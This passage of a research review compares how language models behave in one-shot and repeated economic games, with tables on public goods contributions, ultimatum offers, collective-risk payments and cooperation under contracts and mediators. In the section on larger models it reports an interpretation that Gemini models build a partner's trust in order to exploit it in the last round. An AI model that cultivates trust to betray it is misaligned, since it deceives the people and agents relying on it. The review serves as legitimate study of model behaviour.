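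### The games and the tests

The one-shot games are the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, plus a test of strategic reasoning called the 11–20 game. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 points and receive that amount, and a player who asks for one point less than the other also earns a bonus. The repeated games are a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the four-player public goods game described earlier, and a naming game in which agents meet in pairs and try to pick the same name from a list.

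Bin Tareaf chose open-weight models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Each model played the standard version of each repeated game 30 times and each altered version 10 times. The one-shot games had six standard runs and two runs per altered version, with 50 games in each altered run. R1-Distill completed only one run of the public goods game, so the results for that game cover eleven models.

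Bin Tareaf published the analysis plan about three hours before the first run. It set margins of 10 percentage points for contributions to the public good, 7 for the trust game, and 5 for dictator gifts and ultimatum offers.

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, contributed an average of 55% of the endowment in the opening round, with a standard deviation of 10 points across 30 runs, so the 90% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 58%. People open at about 50%, so a model counts as a match if its whole interval lies between 40% and 60%, as this one does. A model with the same average but only two runs would have a much wider interval and would fail the test.

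### Matching openings, different endings

Eight of the eleven models passed this test in the first round, and none passed it in the last. The table orders the models by opening contribution. Contributions are shares of the endowment, and the ultimatum offer is a share of the sum being divided.

| Player | Opening contribution | Final contribution | Ultimatum offer | Cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemma |
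|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% | 49% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% | 50% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 99% | 22% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 53% | 79% | 49% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% | 51% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 97% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
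| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 22% | 100% |
| People | 50% | 15% | 40% | 20–50% |

Contributions rose in seven models, did not change in three and fell only in Qwen3-32B. Even that decline is unlike the human one, because Qwen3-32B started at 15%, the level at which people finish.

In the same environment, a simulated conditional cooperator's contributions fell from 48% to 7%. This simple program reproduced the human decline, whereas ten of the eleven language models did not. Bin Tareaf also simulated a player that repeats choices that have earned well so far, and its contributions fell by only 3 points. This is weak evidence against the view that people contribute less over time because they learn from their earnings, although a learner with other settings might have adapted faster.

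The match in the first round may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Qwen3-14B and Qwen1.5-7B opened at 50% in every run. Half is an obvious choice when a prompt offers a range from nothing to everything, so an average of 50% need not come from a human-like mix of free-riders, matchers and full contributors.

### Does the opening forecast the ending?

Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between opening and final contributions is 0.74 (author's calculation from the published averages, as are the other correlations between games below). This is above the threshold of about 0.62 for significance at the 5% level with eleven models, so opening contributions look like a fairly good forecast of final ones.

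Most of the correlation comes from three models at the extremes. Qwen3-32B opened lowest and ended lowest, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B gave everything in the first and last rounds. Among the eight models that opened between 40% and 57%, the correlation drops to 0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Those eight ended anywhere from 48% to 99%. Removing the extremes inevitably lowers the correlation somewhat, but most of the models open near the middle, so a developer would need the forecast to work there.

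Opening contributions are even worse at predicting the level of final contributions. Assuming that each model ends where it began gives an average error of 20 percentage points. Predicting the median final contribution, 79%, for every model does almost as well, with an average error of 21 points, even though it ignores differences between models. However, that median is known only after the games have been played.

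Qwen3-14B and Gemma-2-9B are the clearest example of two models that open alike but later play differently. Both open at 50% and match people by the equivalence test. In the tenth round, four copies of Qwen3-14B still give half, while four copies of Gemma-2-9B give almost everything. Each Gemma player earns nearly 32 points in that round, and each Qwen player earns 26.

Model size also had an effect that wasn't detectable in opening choices. Teo ran 360 combinations of settings on Qwen 2.5 models, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models contributed less in rounds 6 to 10, but their first-round contributions weren't detectably different from those of smaller models (p = 0.13).

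### What the one-shot games add

It would be best to compare each model's group play with its dictator gift, because the recipient can't reject the gift. Bin Tareaf's main results table gives no dictator gifts or trust transfers for individual models, only the finding that no model's dictator gift matched the human average. The correlation between dictator gifts and group play therefore can't be calculated from the published averages, but it could be calculated from the full public record of runs.

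The ultimatum offers in the table have a rank correlation of −0.52 with final contributions, so models that offered more tended to end up contributing less to the group. The correlation isn't statistically significant and depends largely on a few models. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B offered 22% but ended up contributing everything or nearly everything, while Qwen2.5-7B made the highest offer, 60%, and had the second-lowest final contribution.

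Ultimatum offers are a doubtful substitute for dictator gifts because an offer alone doesn't show whether the model raised it to avoid rejection. People offer more when the other player can reject, but *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) found this pattern in only five of ten language models. For those five, a high ultimatum offer partly reflects caution. For the others, it may reflect generosity or a habit of splitting evenly.

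Responder choices in the ultimatum game raise a more basic doubt about what one-shot choices measure. Bin Tareaf gave the models a fixed schedule of offers in two versions of the game. In the standard version, rejecting earns nothing, so a responder who wants points should accept any offer. In the altered version, rejecting earns 40 points, so the same responder should reject offers below 40 and accept those above.

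Only R1-Distill, the one model with reasoning training, rejected offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-14B raised its cut-off from 25 points to 33, and two models lowered theirs. Qwen3-32B started rejecting low offers in the altered version, but its cut-off was 30 points, close to where people usually start rejecting, so it accepted offers of 33 and 37 when it could have had 40 by rejecting them.

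Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers in both versions, including offers of 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. In the standard game, its answers look like those of a perfectly self-interested responder, and only the altered game shows that its choices didn't depend on the payoffs. Bin Tareaf concludes that an average from a bargaining game can't distinguish a preference from a failure to respond to the situation. If a score doesn't reflect a preference, there is no particular reason to expect it to predict play in another game.

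Models that cooperated in one repeated game did not consistently cooperate even in the other. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but gave everything in the public goods game. Qwen3-32B cooperated in 95% of its prisoner's dilemma rounds but ended the public goods game giving nothing. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between prisoner's dilemma cooperation and final public goods contributions is −0.17. Both games are ten-round social dilemmas, so if a general cooperative tendency explained the models' play, the correlation should have been positive.

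### A human-like response without the human decline

In people, a table of responses to others' contributions predicts the path of a group's contributions better than a single choice does. Teo tested this measure on the Qwen 2.5 models by asking each one, 20 times at each level, what it would contribute if the others gave an average of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 tokens. The slope of the answers shows how strongly a model responds, and a slope of 1 means it matches every extra token.

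The 1.5-billion-parameter model had slopes of 0.12 to 0.23, depending on how random the sampling was. The slopes were 0.25 to 0.34 for the 7-billion model and 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32-billion model, whose range is close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo gives for human conditional cooperators.

When asked alone, the largest model seems to respond to others much as people do. But in groups, contributions by the 32-billion-parameter models rose by an average of 0.145 tokens a round, while those of the human groups in Teo's comparison fell by 0.91. Contributions did not fall as fast as people's under any of the 360 combinations of settings, and the few combinations in which they fell at all came from a single small model.

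Teo takes this to mean that the models don't revise their beliefs as the game goes on. The slope on its own can't establish that, because it leaves out how much a player gives when the others give nothing. Take two groups whose members all have a slope of 0.57, open with 10 tokens and expect each round to repeat the last (author's arithmetic):

| Tokens given when others give nothing | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Level the group approaches |
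|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 10 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 14.0 |

Both groups respond to others equally strongly, but one group's contributions fall and the other's rise. Each group's contributions approach the starting amount divided by one minus the slope, where the starting amount is what members give when others give nothing. The students in Zurich had a starting amount of about 1 token, so their rule predicts a decline towards 2 tokens. A model with a human-like slope and a more generous starting amount would produce the rising contributions that both Teo and Bin Tareaf observed, even if it revised its expectations perfectly. Teo's table reports the slopes but not the starting amounts, so it can't show whether the rise comes from generous starting amounts or from how models revise their expectations.

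The comparison is also less exact than it seems, because the group trend averages over many settings. Some of these use models without instruction tuning, which Teo found contribute less in the first round and in later ones.

### The last round in larger models

SILICA tests small models, and Bin Tareaf says its results don't establish how frontier models behave. Affonso tested larger commercial models in ten-round cooperation games, and several of them did cooperate less as the game went on.

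| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99–100% | 56–57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% |

Claude Opus cooperated most in both the first and last rounds, but the opening choices of the other two models were a poor guide to how they finished. Gemini 3 Pro opened more than 80 points ahead of GPT-5 Nano and finished no higher. The gap between Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro grew from 13 points in the first round to 57 in the last. Gemini 3 Pro was still cooperating more than half the time in round 9, then stopped completely in the final round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. In people, cooperation in the final round is typically between 10% and 20%.

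Affonso interprets these patterns to mean that the Gemini models build a partner's trust to exploit it at the end and that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that the Claude models may not apply backward reasoning to these games. The two interpretations would give the same first-round score. These rates also pool games against copies, other models and fixed strategies, so they don't show how play develops in any one group.

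Teo's 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model still gave its usual amount in all but one setting.

Some models defect in the last round even when they have no strategic reason to. Bin Tareaf changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earned more in every round whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in the last round 32% of the time. Bin Tareaf found such defection in three of ten models and interprets it as a pattern memorized from published experiments.

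### When the models can punish

Bin Tareaf also ran the public goods game with an extra stage in which agents could spend points to reduce others' earnings. In experiments with people, this usually raises contributions because free-riders give more to avoid being punished. But final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 points of the endowment.

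The median model bought punishment in 97% of its runs, and median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round, an eighth of the endowment. Contributions fell further in models that spent more on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models.

That is the strongest relation in the study, but its causal direction is uncertain. Agents who see contributions falling have more to punish, so the decline might cause the spending as well as result from it. The correlation also includes Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, which never punished anyone and whose contributions never changed. These two form one end of the ranking almost by definition, though the other nine models must also line up reasonably well to produce a correlation of −0.84.

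Teo reports a different failure in the Qwen 2.5 models. The option to punish had little effect on their contributions, and they sometimes punished agents who had contributed, which would discourage contributing if the models responded to punishment.

Measures of generosity wouldn't have picked out the models that coped with punishment. The two that never punished made ultimatum offers of 50% and 22%, near the top and the bottom of the range, and opened the public goods game at 50% and 100%. Rejection of ultimatum offers is a better candidate for a predictor, because a responder who rejects gives up points to make the proposer lose more. Qwen3-8B fits this idea, since it accepted every offer and never bought punishment, but Qwen3-14B rejected low offers and also never punished anyone in the group game. Comparing rejection rates with punishment spending across all the models would test the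 idea, and the public run data should allow it.

### Swapping two options

SILICA also tests how far results depend on the prompt. Some changes alter what the agents are told, such as their persona or the group size. Others only present the same information differently, for example by listing the actions in another order or laying out the persona as a table.

Changes of content shifted behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes of presentation in 8 of 71. Bin Tareaf regards the first kind of sensitivity as defensible, since a player told to be selfish ought to act differently. The second kind is rarer but can be very large:

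- Reversing the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, which lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 40.
- Laying out the persona as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's public goods contributions by 21 points of the endowment.
- The same table stopped Phi-3-mini from ever agreeing on a name in the naming game, where it had previously done so in 90% of runs.

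Swapping the order lowers Qwen3-14B's rate from 85% to about 27%, so a researcher who used only one order would call the model either cooperative or mostly selfish, depending on the order. The average of the two rates is 56%, which the model shows under neither prompt. It is still a safer basis for comparing models than either figure alone, provided the researcher also reports the gap.

This was a repeated game, and SILICA's one-shot games have too few runs to test the same effect properly. Still, the two runs per version suggest that some one-shot scores are just as fragile. Changing only the presentation moved ultimatum offers by nearly half the sum being divided in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, but did not change them in the three older Qwen models.

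Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) provide stronger evidence on one-shot games in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They wrote many descriptions of each of seven one-shot tasks, including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, keeping the payoffs identical but varying the framing and style. A proposer might be "Participant 365" in one description and "Employee 47" in another. For each model, they used some of the descriptions to fit a simple rule that predicts its choices from the payoffs, then tested the rule on a description they had held back.

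They compared this rule with one fitted directly to the held-back description. The two should predict equally well if the model responds only to the payoffs, but this rule often predicted substantially worse. Asking the models to reason step by step helped on average but made some cases worse. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, did better than the others.

Predicting a model's dictator game choices under a new description is easier than predicting its group play, because the game, the payoffs and the model stay the same. A dictator score that fails this test is a poor basis for predicting what four copies of the model will do over ten rounds.

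Step-by-step reasoning isn't a neutral fix either. In SILICA's prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round by default, and asking it to reason before answering lowered its cooperation by 99 points. An individual score collected without reasoning would be of very little use for predicting how the same model behaves as an agent that reasons before acting.

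## Contributions that ignore the stakes in the collective-risk game

A model is hard to measure if its play changes when a game is reworded but the payoffs stay the same. Another test keeps the wording and changes the payoffs, which should change how a model plays if it weighs the consequences of its choices. Huynh and colleagues ran this test on five models with the collective-risk game, which was devised to study how groups deal with climate change. Versions of the game also appear among Kumar and colleagues' six predictors of teamwork and in the experiments where models write their strategies as code.

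### When contributing pays

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others paid. Nobody gets this money back. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, there is a known chance *p* that everyone loses everything. A player who has paid *x* units in total therefore expects to end with:

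- 40 − *x* if the group reaches the target
- (1 − *p*)(40 − *x*) if it does not

An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. The table compares a group in which everyone contributes this fair share with a group in which no one contributes.

| Risk of losing everything | Each player expects if nobody pays | Each player expects if everyone pays 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 20 |
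| 10% | 36 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 4 | 20 |

The group would spend 120 units to avoid an expected loss of 24 units at a 10% risk or 216 units at a 90% risk. On average, paying makes the group better off only when the risk is above 50%.

The same figures apply to one player whose five partners each pay 20, because the partners leave the pool 20 short. If the partners pay nothing, a single player can add at most 40 units, which is too little to reach the target, so anything it pays is wasted. Players also have an incentive to leave the cost to others, since whoever pays less ends up with more than the others unless everyone loses everything.

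These figures are averages, and a player who strongly dislikes risk might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. Such a player could reasonably pay the fair share even when the risk is low. When the risk is zero, though, paying helps nobody, because everyone keeps their remaining money however much is in the pool.

### Five models at eleven levels of risk

Six copies of one model played ten games at each risk level from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. The prompt gave the rules and every player's past payments but not the running total. The table shows each player's average total payment per game.

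| Model | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | Games reaching the target, out of 100 with some risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 77 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | |

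Four models paid roughly the fair share at every positive risk. Grok 4.20 paid far more, and its payments rose somewhat with the risk, but the rise disappeared when Huynh and colleagues reran the same prompt. Human groups playing under the same rules did respond to the stakes. Half reached the target at 90% risk, and none did at 10%.

Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero. The exception was GPT-5.6 Luna, which contributed nothing at zero risk but the fair share at 10%. Its contributions did not differ between low and high risk.

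The prompt may explain part of this. It gives players no explicit goal, but it says that the group "must" reach the target and calls the pool a "climate account", so a model could reasonably treat reaching 120 as its task. Neutral wording made little difference, and the same four models still contributed at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues then kept the neutral wording and added an opening that told each player it cared only about its own final cash.

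| Model, with the goal stated | 0% | 10% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Much of the giving at zero risk therefore depends on leaving out the goal. Even with the goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at 10% risk to paying the fair share at 90%. At 10% risk, its players still wasted the 7.7 units they each paid, because no group reached the target. With the goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played as a very cautious person might. The researchers tried only one wording of the goal, so another might work better or worse.

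Poor arithmetic can't fully explain why payments barely changed with risk. The models were asked whether a player earns more on average by paying the fair share and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. In the same games, these three models paid an average of 20.1 units at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%. Qwen3-235B always answered that paying nothing earns more, yet it paid 18 units in those games. However, the question states the comparison explicitly, while a request for the next payment does not.

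### Telling a habit from a considered response

Suppose two models play at 90% risk, each in a group with copies of itself. One contributes 2 units every round out of habit. The other calculates the payoffs and contributes its fair share because doing so is worthwhile. Both groups reach the 120-unit target and every player keeps 20 units, so their play doesn't distinguish the two models. At 10% risk, the first group would still contribute 120 units, while the second would contribute nothing.

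Results from a single risk level can be misleading. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players got almost exactly the best possible result when the risk was 50% or higher, but 99.7% of the players contributed 2 units in every round, including those in games with no risk.

Changing a model's partners can also help separate habit from judgement. Huynh and colleagues placed one copy of each model with five simple programs that always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4 or copied the group's average. They found the best reply by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of ten payments. Against partners who always pay 0 or always pay 4, the best reply is to pay nothing, because the group either can't reach the target or will reach it anyway. The models paid something in all 500 games with such partners.

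This test is harsh because a model can't know in the first round how its partners will play. A fairer test counts only what the model contributes after its partners' moves have settled the outcome, usually from round 7 onwards.

| Model | Units paid after the target is out of reach (partners pay 0) | Units paid after the target is met (partners pay 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
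| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Three models almost completely stopped contributing, so they react to the state of the pool, but they hardly react to the size of the risk. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in payments, and risk for at most 5%. Risk would account for half of the variation for a player who always chose the best reply. Some of the waste by Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 may have occurred because they lost track of the total, which the prompt didn't show.

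### What one choice forecasts

In the games with scripted partners, every model except Grok 4.20 opened with 2 units every time. Multiplying that opening by ten gives a forecast of 20 units, and the average contribution in groups of copies was within about 2 units of that at every risk level above zero (author's arithmetic). A forecast can therefore succeed simply because the model does the same thing alone and in a group. The same explanation fits the two Qwen3 models that contributed everything in the first and last rounds of Bin Tareaf's public goods game.

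But a forecast that is off by only 2 units per player can miss a group's failure to reach the target. Qwen3-235B paid 2 units in almost every decision through round 9, and then 95% of its players paid nothing in round 10. Most of its groups ended at or near 108 units, just short of the target. At 90% risk, a player who has paid 18 units in such a group can expect to end with 2.2 units, nearly 90% less than the 20 they would have kept if the group had reached the target.

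Grok 4.20's first move predicted the rest of the same game well but the next game poorly. It opened with 4 units in 103 of 200 games and with 2 in the others. It went on to contribute an average of 38.0 units after the higher opening and 23.3 after the lower one. A researcher who observed a single opening would therefore have forecast either high or low contributions in other games, more or less at random.

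An opening choice also can't show what a model will do when the conditions change:

- Deleting two phrases that hinted at an equal split raised Qwen3-235B's average payment from about 18 units to 35. Its groups then always reached the target but earned less, because they overpaid.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target with its own copies, but five of its copies with one Qwen3-235B player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.
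- Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same partner reached it in all 30, because they usually paid slightly more than the fair share.

Gemini's exact habit looks ideal in self-play but leaves no margin for a partner that stops early.

A model's earnings inside a group also poorly predict group success, since the member who contributes least always looks best. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that tend to copy whichever model earns more. Qwen3-235B came to dominate, and groups reached the target in 47% of games at 90% risk, compared with 76% if a model had been picked at random. In a population of 30 agents, where groups form at random, the same process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

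### A fixed depth of reasoning

Teo explains the models' rigid play differently. In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about others, and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to players one level below. Teo argues that training ties a level to each kind of game, that larger models play at higher levels, and that a model keeps its level in every round instead of updating its beliefs.

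The main evidence for levels of reasoning comes from a guessing game in which 18 players each pick a number from 0 to 100. The player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players pick 33 and level-2 players pick 22. People in the original experiment averaged about 37, with guesses spread over several levels. Each Qwen 2.5 model mostly guessed one or two numbers, and larger models generally guessed lower.

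Two models broke the pattern. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when compressed to four bits but 44.5 at eight bits. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 at every randomness setting. That is less than one step of reasoning from a starting point of 50 but exactly two steps from 100, so its reasoning level depends on which starting point the researcher assumes. The same model responded most strongly to others' contributions in the public goods game, which its guess would not have predicted.

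Level-k theory also fits the public goods game poorly. Free-riding always earns the most, so self-interested players at level 1 and above should all contribute nothing. Teo measures depth of reasoning in this game by how strongly a model matches others, but matching could just as well reflect imitation or a sense of fairness.

The idea that a model has a fixed response to a type of game fits the results better. Teo's largest model reacted to whether the game had a fixed end but hardly at all to the last round. GPT-5.6 Luna similarly reacted to the presence of risk but not to its size. Qwen3-235B, from the same developer as Teo's models, changed its play in the last round. But it stopped contributing just as often when the group needed its contribution as when it didn't, which suggests a habit tied to the round number.

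### Models that responded to incentives

An earlier study by some of the collective-risk experiment's researchers found much less rigid play. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large or GPT-4o play a ten-round public goods game. In each round, a player either contributed 10 units or kept them. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split it equally.

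| Multiplier | What contributing costs a player, after its share of the return | Each player's gain if all three contribute | Weight on others' payoffs needed to contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.3 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 2.9 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.02 |

Cooperation generally rose with the multiplier. The study describes this as a rational response to incentives, but a player who cared only about its own payoff would keep its units at all three multipliers. The last column (author's arithmetic) shows that a player who gives some weight to others would cooperate more as the multiplier rises, so the result looks more like a social preference than selfish calculation.

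Cooperation started at roughly 40% to 60% and fell over the rounds, as it does in people. It usually fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. Among players told to be cooperative, the gap between the languages reached 29 percentage points. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, while Mistral Large played almost identically in both languages. Each average comes from only six to ten runs, so small differences between the curves may be noise.

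The prompts probably explain part of the contrast with the collective-risk game. The earlier study told players to maximise their personal payoff and worked through examples, including the loss to a lone contributor. The standard collective-risk prompt stated no goal, and its only worked example showed a player who pays 2 units every round and keeps 20. Adding a goal to that prompt sharply reduced giving at zero risk, which supports this explanation. But the prompts can't explain all of the contrast, because Teo's competitive prompt also told players to maximise their own earnings, and contributions still rarely fell over the rounds.

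Players in the earlier study also had instructions to be cooperative or selfish. Selfish players contributed at most about 2% of the time, so the average opening rate may partly reflect the mix of instructions. That study's game also had no target. In the collective-risk game, any model can divide the target of 120 by six players and ten rounds to get 2, which is also the middle option. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite kept contributing exactly 2 even without the hint, so the target alone seems enough to suggest the number.

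No model appears in more than one of the three studies, which also makes their results hard to compare. Testing the same models in both games, with the same stated goal and no personalities, would show whether the results differ because of the game or the model. The test would also need more than one language, since the collective-risk study used only English and GPT-4o's cooperation in English poorly predicted its cooperation in Vietnamese.

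## One-shot defection against play under repetition, sanctions and contracts

In the collective-risk game, most models contributed about the same amount whatever the stakes. Tewolde and colleagues made larger changes to the rules of their games, so that a selfish player could gain by cooperating. When models played each game once under the ordinary rules, all the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Under some of the new rules, groups of the same models cooperated most of the time.

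### Four dilemmas played once

The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B, and the older GPT-4o. The models met each other in every combination in four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as before (2 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 and 0 otherwise).
- In the public goods game, three players each keep one unit or contribute it. Each contributed unit returns half a unit to every player.
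- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the proceeds. They get 10 points each if the first invests and the second shares, but an investor whose partner keeps everything gets 0 and the partner 20. If both play selfishly, each gets 4.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both get the lower price, plus 2 points for the cheaper seller and minus 2 for the other. Undercutting a partner by one point therefore pays at every price above 2.

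Each model was prompted to maximise its own points, so a model that defects may simply be following instructions. Its choice is weak evidence of how much weight it would give to others by default.

GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated. It did so about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its unit roughly 80% of the time. Generosity is a doubtful explanation, because in some cases the model worked out that one action always earned more and still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

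### When cooperating becomes the selfish choice

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, with a chance *d* of another round after each one. One player cooperates until either player defects, and then defects forever. A partner that always cooperates expects 2/(1 − *d*) points in total. A partner that starts defecting now gets 3 points in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

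| Chance of another round | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 3 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 10 | 7 |

The same selfish partner defects in the first two rows and cooperates in the last. The first row corresponds to a one-shot game, so defection there doesn't show what a player would do when cooperating gives it a higher payoff.

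If selfish players know which round is the last, the backward reasoning from the centipede game would lead them to defect from the start. Even if they don't know, repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation. Cooperating with a partner who always defects only loses points, so two players who expect each other to always defect have no reason to cooperate.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

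Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation pay:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again with an 80% chance after each round and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players change partners every round but see each new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners behaved.
- A mediator is a fixed rule that plays for anyone who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 points by delegating and 1 by defecting on its own.
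- A contract moves points between players. If every defector has to pay its partner 2 points, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting, whatever the partner does.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

The next table shows cooperation rates calculated for this report from the study's average payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the average payoff is 1 point plus the share of players who cooperate. The trust column shows only how often the first player invested, because sharing the proceeds doesn't change the total payoff. The last column shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved across all four games.

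| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Trust (investing) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played once | 10% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 78% | 80% |

Repetition worked much better between two players than among three. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often kept their unit in the first round, even though they knew more rounds were likely. Contracts were no less effective with three players, probably because a signed contract makes the best action obvious and players have little need to guess what the others will do.

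The results under repetition don't show whether the models weighed future rounds as the theory assumes. Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma at 70%, 80% and 90%, and cooperation stayed between 77% and 86%. But cooperation is in a player's interest at all three levels. A test at 30% could have distinguished a model that weighs future rounds from one that cooperates whenever the prompt mentions them. Under the simpler form of reputation, cooperation fell from 54% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

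### Whether the one-shot ranking survives

In one-shot play, five of the six models nearly always defect and GPT-4o cooperates more often, so one-shot play separates the models into only two groups. The table shows each model's average earnings across the four games and all partners, scaled so that 0 is what a player earns if everyone defects and 1 is what it earns if everyone cooperates. Scores can exceed 1 under contracts because players can pay each other.

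| Model | Played once | Repetition | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o, the one-shot cooperator, earned the least in every column. A model can earn little either because others exploit it or because it fails to cooperate when cooperating would earn it more. In one-shot games, GPT-4o earned little because others exploited it. With mediators, failure to cooperate seems the better explanation, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't delegate even when delegating was the better choice. GPT-4o was therefore the most cooperative model in one-shot games but among the least cooperative with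 mediators.

The one-shot result also can't distinguish the other five models, although their scores with a mediator range from 0.58 to 0.87. The differences are less clear under repetition, where all six models' scores lie within about 0.15 of each other and each has a reported uncertainty of at least 0.12.

Cooperation also depended on which models made up the group. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-earning models gradually replace lower-earning ones. Under repetition, the average score rose from 0.59 in the even mix to 0.99 in the final population. Without any mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. A forecast for a mixed group may therefore fail once operators start replacing the lower-earning models.

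### Choosing a group that can punish

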